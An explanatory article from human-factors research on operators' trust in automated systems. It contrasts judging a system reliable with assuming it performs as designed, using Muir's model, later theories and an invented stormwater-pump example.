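# Trust in automation: judging that a system is reliable and assuming that it performs as designed

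## Two ways to trust an automated system

Trust in automation is people's attitude towards machines that do part of their work. It is a subject of human factors, the field that studies how people and technical equipment fit together, and it grew in importance as computers took over the minute-by-minute control of aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. The people who operate these systems now mostly watch, and step in when something goes wrong or when they think it is about to. How much they trust the machine affects how closely they watch it and how readily they take over. They can trust it too much and leave a failing machine to run, or trust it too little and take over from a good one, doing its work worse themselves.

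The operator of an automated system supervises it and can intervene or take over. She can trust the system in two ways. She can judge from evidence that it will do the job, knowing that it might not, or she can assume that it will perform as designed, without weighing evidence each time. This distinction follows one reading of human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir's 1987 and 1994 accounts of trust in machines.

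### Supervisory control, and a pump

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, trace the name to the supervision of staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the staff's role. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also "closes the loop" by measuring the process, acting on it and measuring again without waiting for the person. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the doors from closing automatically.

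An invented example is more useful here because it gives the operator more to do. Rainwater collects in a basin under a road, and a pump lifts it out. If the water rises too far, the road floods. An automatic controller reads the water level from a sensor and adjusts the pump's speed to keep the level below two metres. An operator in a control room some distance away sees the level as a number on a screen. She can turn a switch beside the screen from "auto" to "hand" and set the pump's speed herself.

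Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions, and the pump operator's work includes all of them. She plans (heavy rain is due, so the basin should be nearly empty by evening), instructs the computer by entering a lower target level, monitors the controller, intervenes with the switch if necessary, and learns from the night for the next one. She moves quickly between monitoring and making small adjustments, but what she learns affects her plans only after a long delay.

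The pump operator has to rely partly on trust because she cannot check everything. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor of a complex, partly automated system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, and might not be able to take it all in even if the information were available. The operator sees a number rather than the water or the state of the motor, and some of what she does next depends on what she believes about the equipment that produces that number.

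### Judging and assuming

Suppose two operators work alternate shifts at this station. Ruth has watched the controller for seven months, including during four heavy rainfalls. She has compared the number on the screen with the gauge painted on the basin wall, and she remembers the night when the controller was slow to speed up. Tonight's forecast is about as bad as the worst of those four rainfalls. She concludes that the controller will keep up, and she knows that she could be wrong. This is trust as judgement, in which a person concludes from evidence that she can rely on a system before the outcome is known.

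Martin, who started in the same week, assumes that the controller works. He knows from the manual that it keeps the water below two metres, and he has never checked whether it does. He has not judged a failure to be unlikely, because he has not considered whether one could happen.

Ruth and Martin differ mainly in whether they weigh evidence, and only incidentally in where their information comes from. An operator who had never seen the pump run would still be judging if she looked up the heaviest inflow for which the makers had tested the controller, compared it with tonight's forecast and decided that there was room to spare. Ruth could also come to trust the system as Martin does. If the next two years go well, she may stop looking at the gauge on the wall, and she will then trust the system because of past evidence without considering any new evidence.

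Neither attitude guarantees a correct answer. The coming rainfall may be unlike Ruth's four, and Martin may be right about the pump. His attitude is also common, and nobody can work without it. Ruth has probably never tested the wiring between the screen and the switch, and assumes that selecting "hand" will give her control of the pump. One person can therefore judge that one part of an installation is reliable and assume that another part performs as designed.

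Whether Martin's attitude counts as trust depends on the definition. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Martin's attitude fits this definition, since the situation has to be uncertain and tonight's is, whether or not he has noticed. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, defines trust as a person's propensity to submit to vulnerability and unpredictability and still use the automation. If submitting to a risk means accepting it knowingly, somebody who has never considered that the pump might fail can hardly be said to submit to it. Sheridan also observes that the field has no agreed definition of trust, so usage can't settle the question. Lee and See's wider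 definition is more useful here because it covers both operators.

### Trust, trustworthiness and what the pump can do

In Lee and See's sense, the operator's trust in the pump controller is her attitude that it will help her keep the road dry when she cannot be certain of this and would suffer if it did not. Trustworthiness is a property of the controller and consists of what it can actually do. Sheridan makes this distinction and notes that some writers blur it by treating trustworthiness as another of the user's opinions. He thinks researchers could measure properties of the automation itself, including its freedom from error, its usefulness for what matters most, and its robustness, which is the ability to handle variations of the task. A robust pump controller would work as well with a basin full of leaves as with a clean one. Sheridan adds two other properties, whether the user can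 understand what the automation is doing and whether it gives notice of what it will do next.

Operators act on the qualities they perceive in a controller, so good design that they cannot see does not increase their trust. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that, in supervisory control generally, an operator who does not perceive a system as trustworthy may spend much additional time checking its lower-level functions, even if the system is trustworthy.

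The everyday word "reliable" covers two properties of the pump that need separate names. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, distinguish a system that does not break down from one that consistently makes correct decisions, and they use "competence" only for the second. Here, reliability means how consistently a system works without failure over time, and competence means how well it does its task. A controller that has run for three years without a stoppage but always speeds the pump up ten minutes too late is reliable but not very competent. One that matches the pump to the rain very well but trips its fuse every other week is competent but not very reliable. Engineers who build such equipment also use a broader term, dependability, which Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define to include reliability,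 availability, safety, integrity and maintainability.

Martin's trust refers to a specification, the written statement of what a system must do and under which conditions. The system's design conditions are the range of circumstances for which its makers specified and tested it. The pump's specification might require it to keep the water level below two metres as long as no more than 400 litres flow in each second. The road can still flood even if the controller meets this specification exactly. For this reason, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, count an inadequate specification among the causes of failure, alongside a system's departure from its specification.

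Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. Suppose the controller can hold the level at flows up to 400 litres a second. If Ruth believes it can manage about that much, her trust is well calibrated. If she believes it can manage 600, she overtrusts it and will leave it alone for too long on a very wet night. If she puts the limit at 200, she distrusts it, in Lee and See's sense, and will take over on nights when she could have left it running. Lee and See add two refinements that matter for measuring calibration. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a new sensor makes the controller far better and Ruth's opinion of it hardly changes, her resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator with high specificity may trust the speed control but doubt the alarm, or trust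 the whole installation on most days but less in the hour after a branch has blocked the intake.

An operator's calibration doesn't show how they reached their estimate. Martin, who relies on the manual, would put the pump's limit at 400 if asked. As long as the pump performs to its specification, he is as well calibrated as Ruth, possibly better. The difference between them would matter if the pump had worn and could now manage only 300, because Ruth would have some chance of noticing and Martin would have very little.

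### When trust and reliance part

Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the pump's switch on "auto". Lee and See place it at the end of a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to acts. Trust is the attitude, and other factors also affect whether it leads to an intention to rely on the system and whether that intention leads to reliance.

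The clearest case of using a system without trusting it is overload. On a bad night, Ruth has alarms from two other stations, a colleague on the telephone and a controller that she stopped trusting when it misread the level that afternoon. She still leaves it on "auto" because she has no time to run the pump herself and a doubtful controller is better than nobody. Someone who looked only at the switch would wrongly conclude that she trusts it. Balfe and colleagues similarly observe that operators may prefer even unreliable automation to manual work that they cannot keep up with.

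An operator may also think highly of the controller and still run the pump by hand, because switching the controller on takes more time or effort than it saves, because she has even more confidence in herself, or because she wants to stay in practice. She may even let the pump perform badly for a while to find out how it behaves. Lee and See warn that defining trust as an intention or an act mixes its effects with those of workload and self-confidence, and the pump example supports their warning. Sheridan's definition carries some of this risk because it allows actual use of the automation as a measure of trust. Reliance is also seldom all or nothing. Ruth, for example, can leave the controller on and check it every five minutes.

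Trust and reliance still influence each other. Lee and See note that when automation carries out an action, as in their example of controlling a pump, the operator can observe it at work only while she relies on it. Once Ruth has turned the switch to "hand", she learns nothing more about how the controller would have handled the rain. An operator who distrusts the automation from the start may never collect the evidence that would change her mind.

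Judging that a system is reliable and assuming that it performs as designed can be hard to tell apart because both can lead to the same behavior. Ruth and Martin both leave the switch on "auto" through seven months of shifts, so a log of its position would not show that their attitudes differ. To find the difference, someone would have to learn what they look at and why, or see what they do when the pump fails.

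### What the evidence has to settle

A sceptic could reply that Martin and Ruth have the same attitude to the pump, and that Martin simply trusts it more. If so, a single scale from distrust to overtrust would be enough. Distinguishing judgement from assumption is useful only if the two attitudes differ in something besides strength.

The two kinds of trust might form differently. Judgement requires a record of what the system has done, so it should develop slowly, while an assumption can be complete on the first day. But researchers differ on how operators first respond to a new system. Sheridan and Hennessy expect a novice to distrust it, and think this is usually appropriate at least in part, while Lee and See point out that an operator with no history with a machine may still trust it based on a clear statement of its purpose. If long good experience regularly turns judgement into assumption,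 as may have happened with Ruth, the two are stages that one operator passes through, and it would be a mistake to sort people into types.

Ruth and Martin might respond differently to a failure. Suppose the water reaches 2.3 metres one night before the pump catches up. Ruth can weigh this against seven months of other nights and trust the system a little less, or trust it less only in heavy rain. For Martin, one such night contradicts what he took for granted, and his trust could collapse. He might also decide that the sensor misread and carry on as before. We can't tell which he would do by reasoning alone.

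The two kinds of trust might also lead to different mistakes. An operator who judges that the pump is reliable, as Ruth does, can go wrong because her evidence is thin or lopsided, for example if she has only seen the pump run through a dry winter and not in storms. An operator who assumes that it works as designed goes wrong when conditions exceed what it was designed for, or when the pump no longer matches its manual, and he may have no warning because he wasn't looking for one. If this is correct, the two operators need different help. Ruth would benefit from wider experience and a better display, but a better display would do little for an operator who doesn't look at it.

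Theory, experiments, fieldwork and accident reports help answer different questions about these two kinds of trust. Theorists can work out whether the idea of two attitudes is coherent and which differences to expect. Experimenters can make a machine fail when they choose and track what happens to trust and reliance afterwards. But their participants are mostly newcomers with little time to get to know the machine, and Balfe and colleagues suspect that some aspects of trust take longer to develop than a laboratory session allows. Researchers in control rooms can study experienced operators whose work has real consequences, but they cannot arrange a failure. Because nobody has a direct objective measure of trust, they have to combine what operators say with what they do. Accident investigators see the harm that misplaced trust can do, but they start from cases that ended badly, so their files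 leave out operators who made the same assumption when the equipment worked.

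## Muir's account of 1987 and 1994

An operator in supervisory control can leave a task to the machine or do it herself. Thomas Sheridan had raised operators' trust several times in writing about such work, but researchers had no theory of what trust in a machine consists of, how it grows, or how it affects the choice between automatic and manual control. Bonnie Muir set out to provide one as a doctoral student in Neville Moray's research group at Toronto. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, trace the experimental study of trust in machines to her doctoral work. She presented her theory in 1987 and developed it in 1994, in the first of two papers called *Trust in Automation*.

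Two later works describe the theory closely. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020), a thesis by a different Lee from the one who co-wrote Lee and See's review, reproduces the main table from Muir's 1994 paper. *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) has an appendix containing Jeffrey Brasher's 1995 literature review, which summarises the same paper. Both are secondary accounts and quote little of Muir's wording.

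Muir started from psychologists' writing on trust between people and found that they disagreed about what it was. Brasher lists five definitions from Muir's 1994 paper. One is a person's confidence that she will find what she wants and not what she fears. Another is a general expectation that other people will keep their word, and a third is the subjective probability that someone assigns to a future event. These are different states of mind. Ruth, who gives the pump a good chance of keeping up with the rain, has considered that it might not. A general expectation that people keep their word can be a habit that someone brings to each new acquaintance without thinking about it. Muir thought the definitions shared some features and showed that trust has several dimensions, but were not clear enough.

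### Barber's three expectations

Muir took her definition from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 described trust as a set of expectations. The first and most general is persistence, the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. People expect the sky to stay up, life to go on and most of their neighbours to behave decently. The second is technically competent performance, as when a patient trusts a surgeon to operate well. The third is fiduciary responsibility, a term from the law of trustees for the expectation that people will carry out "their duty in certain situations to place others' interests before their own". A surgeon who recommends an unnecessary operation for the fee violates this third expectation, even if he or she operates skilfully.

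Muir praised this definition because it "explicitly recognizes the multidimensional character of trust", and she applied each part of it to machines. Persistence matters because physical laws stay constant, so an operator can form a mental model, a picture of how a process behaves, and use it to control the process and predict its next state. Ruth knows that doubling the inflow will fill the basin sooner, and she can know this only because water behaves tonight as it did last month.

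According to Brasher, Muir thought that competence came closest to what people mean by trust in automation, since engineers design a system to perform a task and its users expect it to work properly. Her later experiments with Moray, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), supported this, as operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

Lee adds that Muir combined Barber's idea of competence with a scheme by Jens Rasmussen, who divided human behaviour into three types. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs little conscious thought, rule-based behaviour follows a known procedure, and knowledge-based behaviour means working out a response to an unfamiliar situation. The pump controller's small, continuous changes of speed resemble skill-based behaviour. It may also have a rule, such as running the pump at full speed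 whenever the level passes 1.8 metres. It has no equivalent of knowledge-based behaviour, so if a plastic sheet covers the intake, it will keep speeding up a pump that has no water to lift. An operator who has watched the controller make small changes well for seven months has good evidence about how it handles them. She has much less evidence about the 1.8-metre rule if the water has seldom risen that high, and her good experience may lead her to expect, wrongly, that the controller can deal with the plastic sheet.

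Fiduciary responsibility seems the hardest of the three to apply to a machine. In Brasher's account, Muir kept it because a system can have information, authority or power that its operator lacks. Suppose the pump controller receives readings from a river downstream and sometimes holds water back in the basin to avoid flooding a village there. Ruth cannot see those readings, so when the basin level rises and the pump stays slow, she cannot check whether it should be slow. She has to expect that the system is serving the people it is meant to serve.

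### From predictability to faith

Barber's account covers what people expect of one another, but not how those expectations form. To explain that, Muir used a 1985 model of trust between partners in close relationships by the social psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna. Its three components develop in order.

The first is predictability, the consistency of a partner's repeated acts. A woman notices that the man she has started seeing arrives when he said he would. The second is dependability. After some months, and a few occasions when he could have let her down, she concludes that he is reliable as a person, and no longer just trusts him to do particular things. The third is faith. She believes that he would look after her through a long illness, although neither of them has ever been seriously ill. Rempel and his colleagues wrote that faith allows people "to go beyond the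 available evidence".

Kelly and colleagues stress that predictability and dependability rest on past experience, while faith concerns situations that have not yet arisen. But Lee reports that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna saw faith as building on the other two components, and so as connected with experience. If the woman had watched her partner abandon a sick brother, she would have less reason to have faith in him.

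Muir applied the three components to machines. In Lee's summary, predictability is the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. Dependability is how far operators can rely on the capability of the whole machine, rather than of particular parts. Faith is the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations, beyond what its behaviour has shown so far. Muir also kept their order, predicting that an operator's trust in an unfamiliar machine would rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith.

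The order may not carry over from people to machines. People in a new relationship can take small risks first and larger ones as they learn about each other, but operators often have to depend on a machine from the start. Martin was already relying on the controller to keep the road dry on his first night at the station, so whatever trust he had that night could not have come from observing its consistent behaviour. The order that Muir predicted is more plausible for someone who can watch a machine for a while before depending on it. Her later experiments with Moray found the reverse order.

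### The combined table

Muir combined the two models in a table, with Barber's expectations as the rows and the components from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna as the columns. Each cell gives an example of what a person might expect, and on what basis. Persistence has three rows, one for each kind of order. In the last two rows, Muir wrote "j" for whoever or whatever the person trusts. The table below follows Lee's reproduction, but shortens some of the wording and replaces "j" with "the machine".

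| Expectation | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: physical order | Events conform to natural laws | Nature is lawful | Natural laws are constant |
| Persistence: biological order | Human life has survived | Human survival is lawful | Human life will survive |
| Persistence: moral order | People and computers act decently | People and computers are good by nature | People and computers will go on being good |
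| Technical competence | The machine behaves predictably | The machine is dependable by nature | The machine will go on being dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The machine consistently behaves responsibly | The machine is responsible by nature | The machine will go on being responsible |

An operator at the pump station might fill in the same cells as follows. Muir's entries for the biological order concern human survival, but the operator has more reason to think about leaves.

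| Expectation | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: physical order | Water has always run down into the basin | Water and motors obey physical laws | The same laws will hold tonight |
| Persistence: biological order | The trees by the road have dropped their leaves every autumn | Trees of this kind lose their leaves by nature | Leaves will block the intake again next autumn |
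| Persistence: moral order | The maintenance crew have reported the faults they found | The crew are honest | They will report a fault even if they caused it |
| Technical competence | The controller has responded in the same way to each heavy rainfall | The controller can cope with heavy rain | It will cope with a storm worse than any so far |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The controller has run the pump hard when the road was at risk, even when electricity was expensive | It gives the road priority over the electricity bill | It will protect the road in a situation that nobody has met before |

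The table is useful because a single rating of trust doesn't show the reasons behind it. Two operators might both give the controller seven out of ten, one because she doubts it can handle a severe storm and the other because he suspects the owner has set it to save electricity. New test results might reassure the first operator but would not reassure the second.

One weakness of the table is that its columns, which were made for relationships between people, hardly differ in the row for the physical order. Operators don't notice that water runs downhill and then conclude, months later, that nature is lawful. A more serious weakness is that the first entry in the row for competence is only that the machine behaves predictably. Predictable behaviour is evidence of competence only if the behaviour is also good. An operator who notices that a controller always responds too late will trust its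 competence less, even though the controller is predictable.

### Where judging and assuming fall in the table

The rows of Muir's table list what people expect, and the columns list the levels of experience on which they base those expectations. Neither Lee nor Brasher reports that she also distinguished judging that a system is reliable from assuming that it will perform as designed. That distinction is an interpretation of her table and does not match any single row or column.

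In the table's competence row, the entries under predictability and dependability are conclusions from observed behaviour. They are the table's best examples of trust as judgement, and Ruth's opinion of the controller belongs with them. Trust in the physical order, by contrast, is an assumption, since no operator checks whether water still runs downhill.

But the two are connected. Brasher, following Barber, describes persistence as the foundation of trust. Ruth can learn something about tonight from the four rainfalls only if water, motors and electricity behave as they did before. She takes this for granted, so even a careful judgement depends partly on assumptions. This assumption is harmless because natural laws do not change.

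Martin's attitude is riskier than Ruth's reliance on physics because pumps wear out. He expects the controller to work tonight much as he expects water to run downhill. In the table's terms, he has moved the controller's competence, which can change from month to month, into the row for things that stay the same.

Operators usually hold the expectations in the row for responsibility without having observed much. A machine's behaviour reveals its priorities only when two aims conflict. If electricity has been cheap on every wet night so far, Ruth cannot tell from how hard the controller has run the pump what it will do when electricity is expensive. She could check the record for a wet night when electricity was expensive, and her expectation would then be a judgement. Most operators would not think to do this unless something had made them suspicious.

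Faith goes beyond the evidence, but it can still be a judgement rather than an assumption. Suppose the forecast gets worse, and tonight's storm will be heavier than any the controller has handled. Ruth remembers that the pump ran at about 70 per cent of its full speed in the worst of the four rainfalls. She concludes that it has enough in reserve, and decides to check the level more often than usual in case she is wrong. Martin also expects the pump to cope, but has not thought about it. Both expectations belong in the same cell, under faith in the machine's competence, although Ruth's is a judgement and Martin's is an assumption. The columns classify expectations by how far they go beyond past experience, not by whether the person has used that experience.

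Muir comes closest to describing trust as assumption when she remarks, in discussing competence, that people expect automated systems to work properly because engineers designed them for the task. This expectation rests on the design, so an operator can hold it without having observed anything. In Brasher's account, though, she made the remark to explain why competence suits machines so well, and she did not go on to describe a separate attitude.

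The ordinary English word "trust" also covers both attitudes. Brasher quotes Webster's dictionary, which gives "assumed reliance on some person or thing" as one sense and "dependence on something future or contingent" as another. The second sense fits Ruth, who knows the pump may not work as expected, and the first fits Martin at least as well.

### Calibrating an operator's trust

Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems*, credits Muir's 1987 paper and a later one by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley with the aim that people should place neither too little trust in a machine that works well nor too much in a faulty one. In Muir's theory, trust consists of a person's expectations, so it can be wrong even when the machine has not changed. The operator may not see clearly what the machine does, or she may be comparing it with the wrong standard,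 and these problems have different remedies.

Making the machine's qualities easier to perceive remedies a poor view, and the table helps show which information is missing. To judge predictability, Ruth needs to see the inflow, pump speed and water level together to tell whether the controller responds the same way each time. To judge dependability, she needs records from a range of conditions. For a storm outside her experience, she needs to know the heaviest inflow at which the makers tested the pump.

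Brasher suggests that operators keep a log of a system's behaviour and trust it with low-risk tasks before riskier ones. He adapted both ideas from a counselling programme for students who found it hard to trust other people. Starting with low-risk tasks would give operators some of the gradual experience that partners have in a new relationship. However, he wanted to increase operators' trust, and calibration sometimes requires reducing it. A log can do either, provided that the operator also records when the system performs poorly.

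An operator who applies the wrong standard needs realistic criteria. If Ruth believes the water will never pass two metres, she will regard 2.1 metres as a breakdown, even when the inflow was well above the limit in the specification. Lee cites research by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected perfect automation could stop using it once they found it was imperfect. Kelly and colleagues report a related finding from the same group: people performed better with an automated aid when they knew the conditions in which it was likely to make mistakes. Telling operators about a machine's weaknesses may therefore help them to keep using it in conditions where it works well.

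A system's first errors need particular care because the operator has little other experience of the system to judge it by. If the controller fails in the second heavy rainfall, half of Ruth's record is bad, but if it first fails in the eleventh, she has ten good nights to weigh against the failure. Lee cites evidence that errors early in a person's use of automation reduce both trust and use. Somebody should therefore be available in the first weeks to explain what went wrong and whether it is likely to happen again. A failure caused by a faulty sensor that has since been replaced is little guide to the next storm, whereas a pump that is too small for the basin will fail again in the same conditions. The explanation should not simply reassure the operator, because some new machines are bad, and an operator who loses trust in one of them after its first error is right to do so.

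### Machines and motives

Muir's third column, headed "Faith (in motives)", is open to the objection that machines have no motives. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described faith as a belief that a partner cares, but a pump controller cares about nobody and has no interests of its own to put second to somebody else's. On this view, having faith in its motives or trusting in its responsibility would mistake what kind of thing it is, and the entries about the decency of computers would be a worse mistake. Without all these entries, the table would contain little except physical law and competence, and trust in a machine would amount to a forecast of how well it will work.

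One reply is that the motives belong to the people who designed the machine. Lee's summary is consistent with this, since it describes responsibility in Muir's theory as the expectation that human motives are reliable. The controller has no concern for the road, but engineers decided that it should run the pump hard when the road is at risk, whatever the price of electricity. When Ruth expects the controller to protect the road in circumstances she cannot assess, she is relying on their decision. The reply also explains how an operator could reasonably lose trust in a machine that has never failed her, for example after learning that the manufacturer had concealed a fault in a different model.

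The comparison with a partner is still imperfect. A partner can respond to an illness when it comes, but the engineers made their decisions years ago and will not be at the station tonight. Their good intentions help Ruth only if they foresaw a storm like this one and built the controller to deal with it. Faith in the designers also would not protect an operator if the owner has since changed the settings or a contractor has skipped an inspection.

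Another way to answer the objection is to define the terms without motives. Raeth and Reising, who used Muir's theory to build a computer model of pilots' trust, treat responsibility as whether automation carries out its tasks, as distinct from whether it can. A controller that can empty the basin, but stays idle after a power cut until somebody resets it, has the ability but fails in responsibility. Lee's summary of faith likewise refers only to future performance. Responsibility and faith are easier to observe and measure when defined this way. But responsibility becomes hard to tell apart from reliability, and faith becomes a forecast about unfamiliar conditions, which is roughly what the objector said it was.

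The reply about designers preserves more of Muir's theory, but it makes trust in a machine partly trust in people. That description is accurate for an operator like Martin, who takes for granted that the controller's engineers knew what the station would need, wrote it into the specification, and built a pump that meets it.

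## Later theories of trust as judgement and as assumption

Muir did not separately describe an operator who, like Martin, takes the engineers' work for granted. Most later researchers in management and human factors have treated trust as a person's evaluation of someone or something that could let her down. A sociologist and several philosophers have taken more interest in Martin's attitude, but they were writing about money, other drivers, ladders and solid ground rather than control rooms.

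### Trust weighed against risk

In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". People are willing because they expect the other party to do something important, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Sheridan's definition is similar, in that a person submits to vulnerability and still uses the automation.

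Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, compare Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust with Lee and See's, because researchers on trust in artificial intelligence cite these two most often. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, a favourable view of what the machine will do, while Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treat it as an intention, a willingness to entrust something to the other party. Wisniewski and colleagues argue that the attitude leads to the intention when a person compares what she can expect if she uses the machine, which they call perceived trustworthiness, with what she can expect if she does without it, which they call perceived risk. If using the machine looks better, she is willing to rely on it.

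Their example is a driver on the way to work. Her usual route will probably get her there slightly early. An outdated navigation system suggests local roads, which may be quicker or may have filled with traffic by the time she reaches them. Her trust in the system can be well calibrated in Lee and See's terms, because she judges it accurately, but she can still be wrong to follow it if she underestimates her usual route.

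Comparing trust with perceived risk describes Ruth well. She may think equally highly of the controller on two wet nights, but leave it alone on one and not on the other, when roadworks have closed every other route to the hospital. It describes Martin less well because he never made the comparison, even if one could say that he perceives no risk and that any amount of trust therefore exceeds it.

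### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See also set out what a person's view of a machine rests on. Drawing on earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, they distinguish three kinds of information:

- Performance is what the automation does and has done. Ruth's four heavy rainfalls are information about performance.
- Process is how the automation works, and whether its method suits the situation. Ruth might know that the controller responds to how fast the water is rising as well as to its level, and think this sensible for a small basin.
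- Purpose is why the designers built the automation, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. The makers might have meant the controller for rainwater and never considered a burst water main.

Lee and See match performance, process and purpose to the qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman think people look for in one another. Ability corresponds to performance and benevolence to purpose. Integrity, which means keeping to principles that the other person accepts, corresponds to process. They also match the three to the components that Muir borrowed for the columns of her table, with faith corresponding to purpose. They mention a field study by Shoshana Zuboff (1988), in which operators adapting to new technology went from trial and error to understanding how it worked, and finally to a leap of faith.

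People can reason from one kind of information to another in either direction. Ruth can start from four good nights, infer that the controller's method is sound, and infer from the method that its designers had storms in mind. An operator can also start from the designers' intent, infer that they chose a suitable method, and expect the system to perform well. Martin's trust takes this second form, since he learned the controller's purpose from the manual and inferred from it that the method is suitable and the controller will perform well.

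Lee and See's theory of evaluation includes an assumption about design when they write that operators who know the designer's intent will tend to trust automation to achieve the goals it was designed to achieve. The tendency they describe skips over whether the design achieves its goal and whether the machine still works as designed. The designers may have wanted to keep the road dry but chosen a method that doesn't do it, or they may have chosen well and the pump may have worn out since.

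An operator can also judge purpose, by checking whether tonight's use falls within the designers' intent. Ruth and Martin could both say that they trust the controller because of what it was built for, but Ruth would mean that she had checked the limit, which Martin had seen no need to do.

Lee and See report two findings about trust between people that are hard to combine in Martin's case. Trust that depends on a single basis tends to be fragile, but trust that comes from understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust that comes only from their reliable performance. Martin's trust is based only on purpose. It should break easily according to the first finding but survive a night of poor performance according to the second, so the theory does not predict what he will do after the first flood.

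Lee and See describe trust as the product of analytic processes (roughly, working through evidence), analogical ones (going by what something resembles or what category it belongs to) and affective ones (going by feeling). People trust engineers, for instance, because of the education and regulation behind the title, without knowing how able a particular engineer is. An operator who thinks of the controller as "proper engineering" may be trusting a machine in the same way. Ruth's way of trusting is only one of those their theory allows.

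### Trust before and during use

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in another review called *Trust in Automation*, sorted the findings of 127 studies into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, such as how busy the operator is. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows about the particular system, and has two parts. Initial learned trust is what she has before she uses the system, for example from its reputation or from experience of similar equipment. Dynamic learned trust changes as she uses the system and sees how it performs.

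Hoff and Bashir distinguish initial from dynamic learned trust by when people learn something, which is different from whether they assume or judge. The two distinctions seem to match for Martin, who got his trust from a manual, and Ruth, who got hers from watching, but people can weigh evidence before they use a system as well as afterwards. Martin has been using the controller for seven months, and his trust has not become dynamic in any useful sense because he has not been watching it. Hoff and Bashir's distinction does help researchers decide when to measure trust, since a single questionnaire at the end of a trial would mix what people brought with them and what they learned.

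### Confidence without alternatives

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, an essay first published in 1988, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) distinguishes between confidence and trust in a way that is closer to the difference between Ruth and Martin. He regards confidence as the normal case. For example, people on a Sunday walk expect that cars will not suddenly leave the street and hit them. They more or less ignore the possibility because it is remote and they would not know what else to do about it.

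For Luhmann, trust involves taking a risk that one could have avoided. Someone who could decline to buy a used car or hire a babysitter trusts if she goes ahead although she might be disappointed. He adds that the possible damage must be greater than the advantage she hopes for, since otherwise going ahead would be ordinary calculation. Ruth's case meets this condition, because leaving the switch on "auto" saves her an evening's work, and the damage from a flood could far outweigh that saving.

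Luhmann says a person trusts when she considers alternatives and has confidence when she does not, however likely she thinks failure is. One attitude can therefore turn into the other without any change in the evidence. His example is politics, where elections turn some people's confidence into trust by giving them a choice, and their trust reverts to confidence if they come to believe that voting changes nothing. He also allows that people can see the same act either way. A patient may see going to the doctor as a risky choice or simply as what one does when ill. Martin has a switch beside his screen that would let him run the pump by hand, but it has not occurred to him that leaving the switch alone is a choice.

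Luhmann expects a person who was confident to blame something outside herself when she is disappointed, while one who trusted may regret her own decision. If the road floods, Martin would blame the pump and Ruth would wish she had turned the switch. An interviewer could look for this difference in what operators say after a failure, although operators might have other reasons for blaming the equipment.

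Luhmann's distinction does not quite match the one between judging and assuming. A passenger on the only flight home may have read the airline's safety record carefully, and so weighed evidence without having an alternative. Someone who buys a used car on impulse has alternatives but weighs no evidence. Other writers also use "trust" and "confidence" differently. An article in The Hedgehog Review (2001) describes trust as what people need when they cannot predict how others will behave and so cannot have confidence. By that usage, Ruth's four rainfalls would give her confidence in the controller, whereas Luhmann would attribute confidence to Martin.

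### Trust as not questioning

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, uses the word "trust" for an attitude much like Martin's. In his sense, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. He presents this as one form of trust, alongside trust in other people's goodwill or commitments, and thinks people can hold it towards objects.

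A person with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will work, and also to deflect questions about whether she should. Nguyen takes this two-layer structure from Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which someone who resolves to get up at six intends to get up and also intends not to reconsider when the alarm rings. A person can lose this kind of trust, but only for reasons stronger than those that would ordinarily count against a belief, so a walker who comes across one uneven paving stone does not start to doubt the pavement.

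In Nguyen's view, people need this attitude because their attention is limited. Somebody crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to test each step and can think about little else. On firm ground she can think about other things because she doesn't consider whether the ground will hold. But she is also exposed to harm, because she no longer makes the checks that would have caught a mistake. Nguyen regards the efficiency and the danger as inseparable.

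Nguyen's best evidence that the attitude is distinct from both judgement and reliance comes from his own life. Another driver lost control on a narrow highway and hit his car head-on. Afterwards, Nguyen would have given the same estimate as before of how considerate the average driver is, and he relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer drive without suspicion. This is a single recollection, and what he lost could be described as calm rather than trust, but it does show that a person can lose her readiness to stop questioning others while her estimate of them stays the same.

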